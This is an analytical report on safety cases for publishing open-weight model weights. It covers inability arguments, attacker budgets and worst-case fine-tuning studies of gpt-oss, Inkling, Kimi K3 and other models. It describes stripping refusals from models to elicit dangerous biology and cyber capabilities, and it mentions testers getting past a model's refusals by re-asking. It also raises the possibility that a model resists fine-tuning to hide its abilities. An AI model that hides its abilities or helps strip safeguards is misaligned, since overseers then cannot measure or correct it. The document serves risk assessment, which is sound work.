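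A hosted model's capabilities can also spread to models that its developer does not control. Other companies can train their own models on its replies, a technique called distillation. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic wrote that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. It added that many of the companies that do this on an industrial scale release their models' weights. If so, some of a hosted model's capabilities may end up in files that nobody can withdraw, even if its own weights are never released. Shutting off the hosted model would not affect models already trained on its replies. Anthropic competes with these companies, and it also says that distillation does not produce a model equal to the original.

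A company that can withdraw a model may also be reluctant to do so. Customers pay for a working service and build products on it, so each day offline loses the company money and goodwill. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, report that senior officials spent a day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull its new model voluntarily before the government imposed export controls. Anthropic said it disagreed because the evidence was weak, and its later tests support that. But a company with a lot of revenue at stake would have a reason to conclude that the evidence was weak even when it was strong. A safety case that relies on withdrawal should therefore state in advance what finding would trigger it and who would decide.

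Withdrawing access also harms users, which is a real argument for open weights. The order of June 2026 cut off all users to exclude some of them. Lawfare reports that it damaged trust among AI users around the world, even though the government reversed it. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". A hospital or a foreign government might reasonably prefer a model that nobody can switch off. But the publisher can't give them that assurance without also giving it to people who misuse the model.

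### Staged release

A developer who wants to publish a model's weights can delay that irreversible step with a staged release. The developer first gives a few people access, watches what they do with the model, and widens access if nothing alarming happens. If something alarming does happen, the developer can still change the model or cancel the release.

Thinking Machines Lab recommends monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and vetting of the people who defend computer systems. At each stage, the developer should choose the most open option the evidence supports. The company points out that defenders need to work with capable models to prepare for them, but that every expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse the model. It also thinks the stages have to move quickly, because what defenders learn from one model may soon be out of date.

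A developer can withdraw an app, a programming interface or a fine-tuning service, leaving users with only the replies they have saved. Withdrawal becomes much harder once outsiders can download the weights, because it then depends on those people deleting their copies. Even a gated release to a hundred researchers requires the developer to trust all of them and their computer security.

Casper and colleagues discuss technical arrangements that would give users part of a model while the developer kept control of it. In a split deployment, the user's computer runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest, so the model stops working if the server does. The two machines must exchange data for every token, which slows the model, and users may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, especially if there are few of them.

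Hardware locking would tie a model to certified machines, but those machines need specialised components that many users do not have. A developer could also release the model in encrypted form so that only the developer can encrypt inputs for it. But existing methods handle only models with tens of millions of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), while gpt-oss-120b has more than a hundred billion. Split deployment therefore looks the most practical of these for now, though researchers do not know how hard it is to steal the hidden part of a large model.

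A short trial can't show that a model will rarely cause incidents over several years. Suppose a model would cause 0.1 incidents a day, as in the earlier example, and that incidents happen independently. The chance of seeing none in a 30-day trial is e⁻³, or about 5%. A month without incidents is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 0.1 a day, but a rate slightly below that would still produce about 100 incidents over three years. To show with the same confidence that the model would cause fewer than one incident in three years, the developer would need about nine years without an incident. The trial would also need as many users as the full release, and the developer would have to notice every incident.

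Developers can learn faster if they count attempted misuse as well as successful misuse, since attempts are more common. They can also look for unexpected uses, which may show up within days. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer who offers fine-tuning as a stage before publication will usually not restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse, and they expect that malicious users would then have little reason to disguise their activity. That seems optimistic for the most capable attackers, who have good reason to wait if they know that the weights will soon be available for private use. The trial will then mostly record the behaviour of less careful or less dangerous people.

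## What must an inability claim cover once weights are public?

A developer who publishes a model's weights and argues from inability has to show that the model could not cause serious harm in anyone's hands, for as long as copies exist. Clymer and colleagues set out a standard structure for inability arguments, which has six steps:

1. A red team, meaning people who attack a system in order to test it, has identified ways that users or the AI system could cause the harm if the system were unrestricted.
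2. The red team has designed proxy tasks that are safe to test. A system that cannot do the proxy tasks cannot carry out the harmful strategies either.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning (further training) aimed at them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will keep failing throughout its deployment, even as it learns or people modify it.
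6. The red team can compete with users, and with the system itself, at finding harmful strategies.

### How release affects each step

Release changes the first step least, because Clymer and colleagues already define the harmful strategies for an unrestricted system, "e.g. open-sourced". After release, though, other people can try the strategies the red team imagined and any it missed.

Proxy tasks are harder to choose for an open-weight model. Clymer and colleagues suggest, for example, testing whether a model can use a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, as a proxy for earning money on the internet and copying itself. But a model that fails this test might manage the rest of the work if a person opened the account for it, and nobody can prevent such help after release. The proxy tasks should therefore test the parts of a harmful strategy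 that a user could not easily do for the model.

The third step is to fine-tune the model, as some users will do anyway. Clymer and colleagues suggest that red teamers perform the proxy tasks themselves and then fine-tune the model on records of how they did it. They call this the gold standard for inability arguments. If the model still fails after this training, it probably cannot do the task, at least not in the ways it was shown. Failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, is weaker evidence of inability, because a model that never happens to succeed has nothing to learn from.

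Even good fine-tuning can fail to reveal an ability. The demonstrations may be too few or too similar, the training may go wrong technically, or the model may be able to do the task in a way the demonstrators never thought of. A sufficiently advanced system might also resist the training to hide what it can do. After release, users may find a better way to elicit the ability before the publisher does.

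The fifth step becomes the hardest, because the deployment has no end. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as showing that the probability of a catastrophe stays below some threshold, such as 0.1%, during a fixed deployment window. To extend the window, the developer needs a new assessment. A model with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would reach that threshold in one year. The total risk would be about 3% over 30 years, and would eventually approach certainty if the yearly risk stayed the same. If the yearly risk halved every year, the total would never reach 0.2%. A publisher therefore has to argue about how the risk will change over decades, which no test before release can measure directly.

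Continued monitoring requires secure weights, so the publisher can support the fifth step only by forecasting the model's capabilities and showing a comfortable margin of safety.

Release also makes the sixth step harder because a red team has only weeks or months and the methods known at the time, while users have years and can adopt any method invented later.

### Whose inability?

The "system" in these steps could be the published weights, a fine-tuned version of them, or everything a user builds around either.

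An inability claim about the published weights alone would be true but useless, because the weights by themselves only score possible next tokens, which harms nobody.

An inability claim must cover fine-tuned versions of the model. Clymer and colleagues attribute a catastrophe to a deployment if it would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of AI systems that are part of the deployment or "originate from" it, and a fine-tuned copy originates from the published model. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, so a claim that covered only the original files would leave out a harm that is already happening.

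The user's whole system is harder to judge. Somebody might combine a weak open model with a much stronger one that does all the dangerous work. Blaming the weak model would be unreasonable, and the words "would have been unlikely without" exclude this case because the strong model would have been enough on its own.

Users can add two kinds of ability to a model once its weights are public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between narrow abilities, which people have because of their internal constitution, and wide abilities, which also depend on their surroundings. Two exact internal duplicates have the same narrow abilities, even if one is on a tennis court and the other is in prison. By analogy, two identical copies of a model have the same narrow abilities wherever they run. Connecting a terminal to one copy gives it a wide ability without changing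 its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can also create a new narrow ability.

An inability claim about a published model has to cover two kinds of change. Someone could give the model a terminal, which only adds an opportunity to use abilities it already has, or train it on a programming language it has never seen, which gives it a new ability.

### What counts as being able

Philosophers have often given a conditional analysis of ability. In the simplest version, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has the ability to do something just when they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin define a model's capability in the same way, as what the model would reliably succeed at, under some set of background conditions, if it "tried".

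On this definition, a refusal is not evidence of inability. Suppose testers give a model 100 dangerous tasks, and it declines 80, attempts 20 and succeeds at 12. It has succeeded at 12% of all the tasks but 60% of those it attempted. If the threshold for danger is 50%, the model is below it when refusals count as failures and above it when they are excluded. The 20 tasks it attempted may have been easier than the others, so 60% may be too high. To measure its ability on all 100 tasks, the testers need a version of the model that does not refuse.

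Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes this kind of test. The company tested several versions from different points in training, including "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training to decline harmful requests, and used the highest score any version achieved. Anthropic hosts this model and could have relied partly on its refusals. A determined user of an open-weight model will end up with something close to a helpful-only version.

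The conditional analysis is too lenient toward inability claims in one respect, because it counts only reliable success as ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a weaker sense of ability, in which someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it. For some harms, even an unreliable model may be enough for an attacker who can try many times and tell which attempt worked. The threshold for danger should therefore depend on how many attempts an attacker can make.

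It is also unclear when fine-tuning reveals an ability and when it teaches one. If a few dozen examples bring out a skill, the model had probably learned most of it already, whereas a skill that takes millions of examples was probably taught by the fine-tuning. The difference matters to developers who filter dangerous material out of the training data, but the resulting model is dangerous either way. For a release decision, it is more useful to know how much the fine-tuning costs.

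### A claim with a budget

A publisher can make an inability claim precise by including a budget. As before, s(W, A′) is the success rate of the weights W with the affordances A′, and T is the threshold for danger. Let m be a modification, such as a round of fine-tuning, so that m(W) is the modified model. Finally, let C(m, A′) be the combined cost of the modification and the tools. The claim is then:

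For every m and A′ with C(m, A′) < B, s(m(W), A′) < T.

If B is $100,000 and T is 50%, the publisher is claiming that nobody can get the model to succeed at the task half the time by spending less than $100,000 on fine-tuning and tools.

Unless an inability claim limits the attacker's budget, it would fail for practically any model. Fine-tuning continues the original training process with other data, so somebody with unlimited money could replace everything the model had learned. They could even train a file of random numbers in the same format until it was dangerous. A standard that a file of random numbers fails does not help anyone decide which models to publish. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about safeguards, which developers can make burdensome but not impossible to remove.

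The budget must also be lower than the cost of getting the dangerous capability without the published model. Above that level, an attacker would not need the model, and the claim would provide little information about it.

Estimating C is difficult because users share their work. Suppose a research group spends $500,000 training an open model to be better at biology, for good reasons, and publishes the result. An attacker with only $1,000 can then download the improved model for free. A publisher who considers only what attackers could pay for themselves will therefore set B too low. The inability claim also has to cover improvements that well-funded, well-meaning people are likely to make and share.

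An inability claim that assumes a budget B depends partly on opportunity. An attacker's money, skills and equipment are circumstances, just as a missing terminal is, and the claim holds only while attackers have no more than B to spend. But the developer never controlled how much money attackers had, and publishing the weights does not give them more. The claim can therefore still hold after release, unlike the opportunity-based arguments that lapse.

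An inability claim that holds when the weights are released can lapse later, as computing prices fall. If the price of computing halves every h years, testers who want to match an attacker spending B in t years must spend B × 2^(t/h) today. For example, if prices halve every two years, testers must spend $800,000 today to match an attacker who will spend $100,000 on computing six years from now.

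### Who the attackers might be

To choose a budget, the publisher needs some idea of who might misuse the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes describing attackers by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. The table gives the lowest and highest tier of each.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts in existing apps | Achieves things with AI that nobody has done before |
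| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery of the field |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 people or more |
| Operational infrastructure | What anyone can obtain | Large facilities, sustained over time |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

The financial tiers are based on records of past attacks. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 11 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo about $69 million. A budget of $50,000 would therefore cover most of the Western European plots but not the September 11 attacks or Aum Shinrikyo's programme. The figures are for whole operations, so they probably overstate what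 such groups would have spent on modifying an AI model. OpenAI assumed a seven-figure budget when it tested how dangerous its open-weight models could become.

The taxonomy includes two worked examples. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone with access to a university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and is willing to spend one to six months. The other is a criminal group of five that wants results within a week and has $50,000 to $1 million, good technical skills and little knowledge of its target. A vague phrase such as "moderately capable actors" would fit both, but they require different tests because the researcher mainly needs help with planning and the group needs information.

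Small errors in a profile can matter a lot for an open-weight release. The researcher is rated in the second tier for technical sophistication, which is for people who can run their own models. But the researcher is described as having little experience beyond ordinary consumer apps, which fits the first tier better. Someone in the first tier could not make much use of downloaded weights without help.

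These tiers give 12,500 possible profiles, too many to test. But a model that is safe against one attacker should also be safe against anyone weaker on every attribute. A developer could therefore cover both the researcher and the criminal group by testing against an attacker with the higher tier of each attribute, combining the researcher's patience and knowledge with the group's money, skills, organisation and equipment. This tests whether the attacker and the model can succeed together, but it does not measure how much the model contributes, which may be greatest for someone who knows less.

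Few developers are this specific in public. Of the twelve safety policies in the taxonomy's survey, the one from the company Magic comes closest to stating a budget. It describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others use labels such as "well-resourced" without figures, and some do not describe attackers at all. The survey also found that major developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not published such descriptions, even though they cannot correct a bad assumption after release.

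An attacker's time horizon limits how long one attack can take, but it doesn't limit when an attack can start. The taxonomy cites a study of terrorism in the United States in which 98% of the cases with usable dates took three years or less from planning to conclusion. A group that starts planning ten years after a release would still have three years to plan and carry out an attack, and would have better tools than the red team had.

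### How long a margin lasts

Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring a model's margin of safety with easier versions or parts of a dangerous task, so that testers can see how far the model gets, not only that it failed.

Suppose a model scores 30% on a proxy task, the danger threshold is 50%, and better scaffolds add 10 percentage points a year. The model will reach the threshold in (50 − 30) / 10 = 2 years. The developer of a hosted model could retest it after a year and add restrictions if necessary. If the weights are public, the inability claim would no longer hold after two years, but copies of the model would still be in use.

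Two years may also be too optimistic. If the 30% comes from 100 independent attempts, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points. The true figure could be 39%, which would leave just over a year. If the red team also missed a technique worth 10 points, the figure would already be 49%.

The rate of improvement matters even more. If scaffolds keep adding 10 points a year, every model below the threshold will eventually reach it, and a larger margin only delays this. But if scaffolds add 8 points in the first year and the gain halves each year after that, the total gain approaches 16 points and the score levels off at 46%. A claim with no end date needs evidence that gains will level off, or a margin so large that the model will be obsolete before anyone can close it. Even an obsolete model may be unsafe, because it can still do whatever made it dangerous.

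Models can improve considerably after their original training. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues described chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as a breakthrough that had substantially increased what language models could do. They expected more such advances. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that models succeed more often at cyber tasks when testers let them generate more text. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, earlier tests with low text limits therefore systematically underestimated what attackers could do with a model's help. Attackers can get this improvement by paying for more computing, without inventing a new technique.

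Other gains are modest. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.7% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, as a single agent and 86.6% in a multi-agent setup. The gain was only 3 points, though it removed about a sixth of the remaining failures. A score so close to 100% has little room to rise, so the same method might add more to a model that scores 30%, or it might add nothing. None of this evidence supports a fixed rate of improvement, such as 10 points a year. Breakthroughs arrive irregularly, and one large jump could use up the whole margin.

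The uncertainty matters much less for a very weak model. Clymer and colleagues consider GPT-2, a language model from 2019, unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They still find it difficult to rule out that later modifications could make it dangerous, so they ask for a large margin.

### Why failed tests are weak proof

One success shows that a model can do something, but to show that it cannot, testers have to rule out every method within the budget, and they can try only some of them. If a model fails 300 independent attempts in a row, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate in that setup is below 1%, but they have learned much less about setups they did not try.

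How much a failed search proves depends on how likely the testers were to find the capability if it existed. Suppose they initially think there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain dangerous capability. If their methods would reveal it 60% of the time, a failed search reduces that chance to about 15%. If their methods would reveal it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 2%. The testers observe the same result in both cases, so a developer who reports only that they found nothing leaves out how likely they were to detect the capability, which readers need to interpret the result. The developer could estimate this by asking the testers to find capabilities it had deliberately hidden in other models.

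David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, made an often-quoted version of this point to a Canadian parliamentary committee on 2 February 2026. He said that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", and he did not expect any amount of investment to change this in the foreseeable future (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes him in a discussion of how developers test models today, but Krueger was talking about superintelligent AI, which he defines as systems much smarter than people across the board.

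Tests can provide good evidence about weaker models. If a model fails even much easier versions of a dangerous task after expert fine-tuning, it probably cannot do the real one for now. This evidence weakens as models approach the threshold for doing the task, where a small improvement or a missed technique could change the conclusion.

Anthropic had reached this point with Claude Opus 4.6 by February 2026. The company had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out that a model needed stricter safeguards for autonomous AI research, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. Anthropic still concluded that the stricter safeguards were unnecessary, based mainly on qualitative impressions of the model's work on long, complex tasks and on a survey of its own employees. These judgements may well be right, but outsiders cannot repeat them as they could a benchmark, and the employees were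 judging their own company's product.

As quoted in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Anthropic also could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, and it warned that clearly ruling out the next capability threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible" under its current methods. Because Anthropic hosts the model, it can add safeguards and make a control argument if it can no longer show inability. The publisher of an equally capable open-weight model would have to find another justification or keep the weights private.

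## What have worst-case tests of open-weight models found?

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a study of how dangerous somebody could make it. Before the release, OpenAI had removed the model's refusals and trained it further in two dangerous subjects. The study is the first detailed public example of worst-case fine-tuning, and at least one other developer has adopted the method. The model has since fallen well behind the best open-weight models, so its scores are mostly of historical interest.

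### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open models estimated harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker would change. For example, the released version of their own model, gpt-oss, scored about 0% on a set of written questions about creating biological threats because it always refused.

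The team therefore tested what a capable attacker could do with the model. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. Such an attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could train the finished one much further. To simulate this attacker, the team used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, which few real attackers could match.

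OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The team did not try to maximise the model's self-improvement capability, because it thought the model was too far below the threshold to reach it with extra training.

In biology, a model reaches High, the threshold that mattered for the release, if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, to create known biological threats. Nobody can safely test that directly, so the team used related tasks, most of them harmless, and compared the modified gpt-oss with other models. The most important comparison was with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had already judged to be below High in biology and cybersecurity. If the worst-case version of gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, it should be below High too. The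 team also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

This reasoning depends on the earlier judgement about o3. In biology, o3 may have been close to the High threshold, since by July 2025 OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

### Biology

The team first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. The team then trained it on biology problems with access to a web browser, and tested it in four ways.

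| Test | What it asks for | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is rarely written down | 80% | One point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts |
| TroubleshootingBench | What went wrong in protocols that are not online | Set by 12 scientists with PhDs | Clearly above the other open models |

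On the first test, the model's score rose from about 0% to above the experts' score. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, and less came from new knowledge of the subject. The model still scored below the experts after training aimed specifically at finding errors in protocols. Running many copies of the model on the same question and taking the most common answer did not help.

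SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with the team. On average the modified model did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It did worse than o3 on all of OpenAI's own tests except Tacit Knowledge.

These results are good evidence against relying on a released model's test scores. They also suggest that an attacker could get most of the increase without spending millions of dollars, since others have often removed refusals from open models and web browsers are free. But a rich attacker would probably not get much more than a moderately funded one, at least with the methods the team tried.

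### Cybersecurity

The same approach achieved very little in cybersecurity. The team trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in breaking into a purpose-built program or system to find hidden text. It gave the model a terminal with security software and a browser, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The modified model scored slightly higher on these than the original, but the difference could have been chance, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3.

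The team also tested the models on five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must complete a multi-step attack. Four were easy and one was of medium difficulty, and the team expected a human professional to solve all five. Every model scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints.

Wallace and colleagues explain why removing refusals and giving the model a browser, which had both mattered in biology, made so little difference in the cyber tests. The original model had never refused these tests, so removing refusals changed nothing. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing found something helpful in only 4%.

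To keep the test fair, the team had to block websites that contained solutions to the challenges, but this also removed the pages most likely to help. A real attacker could look up published reports about the software on a target's network, so the 4% browser result may be too low for some real attacks. Still, the difference from biology is large. A browser can add danger when a task requires facts but help very little when it requires hours of work on one problem, so a model's publisher has to test each tool separately for each kind of harm.

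Most of the model's failures came from wasting time on slow commands, having trouble with its tools, abandoning promising approaches and guessing when it should have continued, not from a lack of security knowledge. These weaknesses affect any long task on a computer, and AI companies have strong commercial reasons to fix them.

The team tried several other ways to improve the cyber scores, including training on successful attempts by a stronger model and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points.

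Repeated attempts were more effective, though expensive. The team estimated the chance of at least one success in k attempts with the formula

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success in one attempt and α allows for the model repeating its mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is smaller, each new attempt adds less. For example, a model with a 10% chance per attempt needs 14 independent attempts to have a 75% chance of success, but 174 attempts if α is 0.5. From the scores they had, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. A well-funded attacker might manage that in private, for instance when searching open-source code for vulnerabilities. Against a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

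### What the study could have missed

The team gives several reasons why the model might be more dangerous than its scores indicate. The team trained it on a small dataset that left out important skills. The dataset included many cryptography puzzles, for example, but no previously unknown flaws in real software. The team also used simple scaffolds, although earlier research had found that scaffolds that divide a task among several agents can improve results. Adding back the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data might also help an attacker.

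The comparison with other open models is also uneven. The team did not fine-tune those models or give them the same tools, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This weakens the claim that gpt-oss added little to what was already public, but not the claim that gpt-oss was below High, which rests on the comparison with o3.

The 0% score on the cyber ranges is good evidence that gpt-oss could not carry out such attacks with the methods the team tried, but it doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding. The stronger o3 also scored 0%, so the test could not distinguish between the two models. Runs with hints were easier and gave some information about partial ability.

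OpenAI also had a stake in the result because it wanted to release the model. It reduced this conflict of interest by involving SecureBio and publishing its methods and limitations. Wallace and colleagues say the study contributed to the decision to release the model but was not a final determination of the risk. They also warn that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

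### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, which released the weights of Inkling in July 2026, was the next developer to describe a similar test. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, about eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous it could become.

The internal tests covered the model's knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, its ability to use that knowledge, ordinary misuse, and harmful requests in 17 languages and several media. Of the outside testers, Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for example about suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for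 scheming and sabotage, and tested whether the model could tell that it was being evaluated.

Inkling's developer concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It compared the models' dangerous capabilities and considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

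Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) confirms that testers used "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards, but its published safety scores are for the released model. Inkling scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. On FORTRESS, it scored 78.0% for adversarial prompts and 95.9% for harmless ones. Neither the card nor the company's July essay gives biology or cybersecurity scores for the refusal-suppressed variants.

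Readers therefore know that the company did the right kind of test, but not how close the model came to a dangerous level. Some other figures in the card offer indirect evidence about cyber risk. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a terminal, Inkling scored 63.8% and the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. If general skill at long tasks limits a model's cyber abilities, as it did for gpt-oss, Inkling probably posed less cyber risk than GLM-5.2, but these scores don't measure biological risk.

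Thinking Machines Lab released a second model, Inkling-Small, two weeks later. According to the *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), it is smaller than Inkling, with 276 billion parameters, but does slightly better on some coding tests, such as SWE-bench Verified (80.2% to Inkling's 77.6%). In compressed form it needs at least 180 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 600 for Inkling, so more people can afford to run a model with similar scores. The company also tested altered versions of Inkling-Small and reached the same conclusion about its risk, but again did not publish the altered versions' scores.

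### Official tests of stronger models

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a much stronger model, Kimi K3. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made the model and was planning to release its weights shortly afterwards. AISI and CAISI describe no fine-tuning or removal of safeguards, but the model still attempted every kind of offensive cyber work they asked for.

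ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack and earns credit for the stages it completes. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable hosted models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. If the tasks were independent and equally hard, Kimi K3's 0 out of 41 would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

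The other test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI / CAISI concluded from this that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it access to the network.

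One success in ten attempts gives only a very rough estimate of the true rate, which could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%. At 10%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The test range is also easier to attack than many real networks, because nobody is defending it and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

A year earlier, no model in OpenAI's study had completed a range without hints. The two results aren't directly comparable because the ranges differ, but *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes the same trend on a single test. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, which contains multi-stage attacks. Hosted models began to solve some of its challenges in early 2026, and Kimi K3 later became the first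 open-weight model to do so in Irregular's tests. Irregular ran the model on its own machines, as any attacker could. Kimi K3 had no complete successes on FrontierCyber, a harder test that involves real software.

Irregular attributes Kimi K3's improvement over GLM-5.2 largely to reliability. Kimi K3 kept track of an attack over long sessions, interpreted tool output correctly and recovered from failed approaches. OpenAI had found gpt-oss weak at this kind of work.

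AISI also tested GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, in their released form. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that they performed similarly to hosted models released four to seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. AISI did not try special methods to bring out more of the models' abilities, and says its results are probably slight underestimates.

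The same tests show that repeated attempts have become cheap. At advertised prices, one long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so 367 attempts of that length would cost about $17,000 and $440, respectively. Neither model completed the range, and more attempts might not have changed that. But many attackers could afford repeated attempts with a model that sometimes succeeds.

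Because these testers did not modify the models, Kimi K3's one complete attack is firmer evidence than any of its failures.

### Mistral Large 4 and Amazon Ergo

The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. Mistral reports that the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate among the open models the company measured. Users can train refusals away, so this figure is not evidence that the model is unable to fulfill such requests.

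The same comparison casts doubt on refusal rates even for unmodified models. Mistral found that Kimi K3 refused 94% of the malicious requests, yet the British and American testers had no trouble getting it to attack a simulated network. The wording may explain the difference. Mistral used prompts from published collections of harmful requests, while a technical exercise on a test network may look legitimate to a model. An attacker could describe an attack on a real target as an exercise.

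Mistral also promotes the model's skill at defensive security. The model scored 51% on an index of finding, reproducing and patching vulnerabilities, compared with 41% for Kimi K3. Finding and reproducing vulnerabilities is also useful to attackers, which is a good reason to test what the model could do without its refusals. AISI and CAISI do not appear to have published such a test.

Mistral continued reinforcement learning for three weeks after its model's public preview, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41%. OpenAI's team had expected further training to add little to gpt-oss's general ability, because the model had already been trained so extensively. Mistral's result suggests that some models can gain more, though few attackers have Mistral's resources.

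Amazon's Ergo came out on 1 December 2026, so outside testers have had little time to examine it. The scores Amazon (2026) published at launch cover coding, science and office work. They show that Ergo is good at long computer tasks, with 46.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but they don't measure whether it could help with an attack.

Amazon also ran Mistral Large 4 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and got 30.1%, compared with the 41% Mistral had published. The 11-point difference could come from the settings, the scaffold or the number of attempts. Whatever the cause, a publisher whose model scores 10 points below a danger threshold can't be confident that the model is safe in somebody else's setup.

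For its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot instead removed cyber-related data from training before the planned release of the weights, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The model scored 63.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Amazon's tests, ahead of every other open model in the comparison. It is therefore very capable at general computer work, and only a test after fine-tuning could show how easily users can add the missing cyber skills.

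### Which models have evidence of inability?

| Model | Version tested | Most relevant published result |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Refusals removed, then further training | Biology near o3; 0% on cyber ranges without hints |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small | Released and altered versions | No scores for the altered versions |
| GLM-5.2 | Released version | Step 11 of 32 on average on The Last Ones |
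| Kimi K3 | Unmodified | Completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts |
| Mistral Large 4 | Released version | Refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests |
| Amazon Ergo | Released version | Coding, science and office scores |

The gpt-oss study did support an inability claim about cyberattacks in August 2025. The modified model failed even easy cyber ranges, and several methods of improving it barely helped. The claim is less certain now because users can run the same weights in better scaffolds and train them on examples from much stronger models. It is also less important, because someone who wants an open model for hacking can now use Kimi K3 and has little reason to spend a million dollars on gpt-oss.

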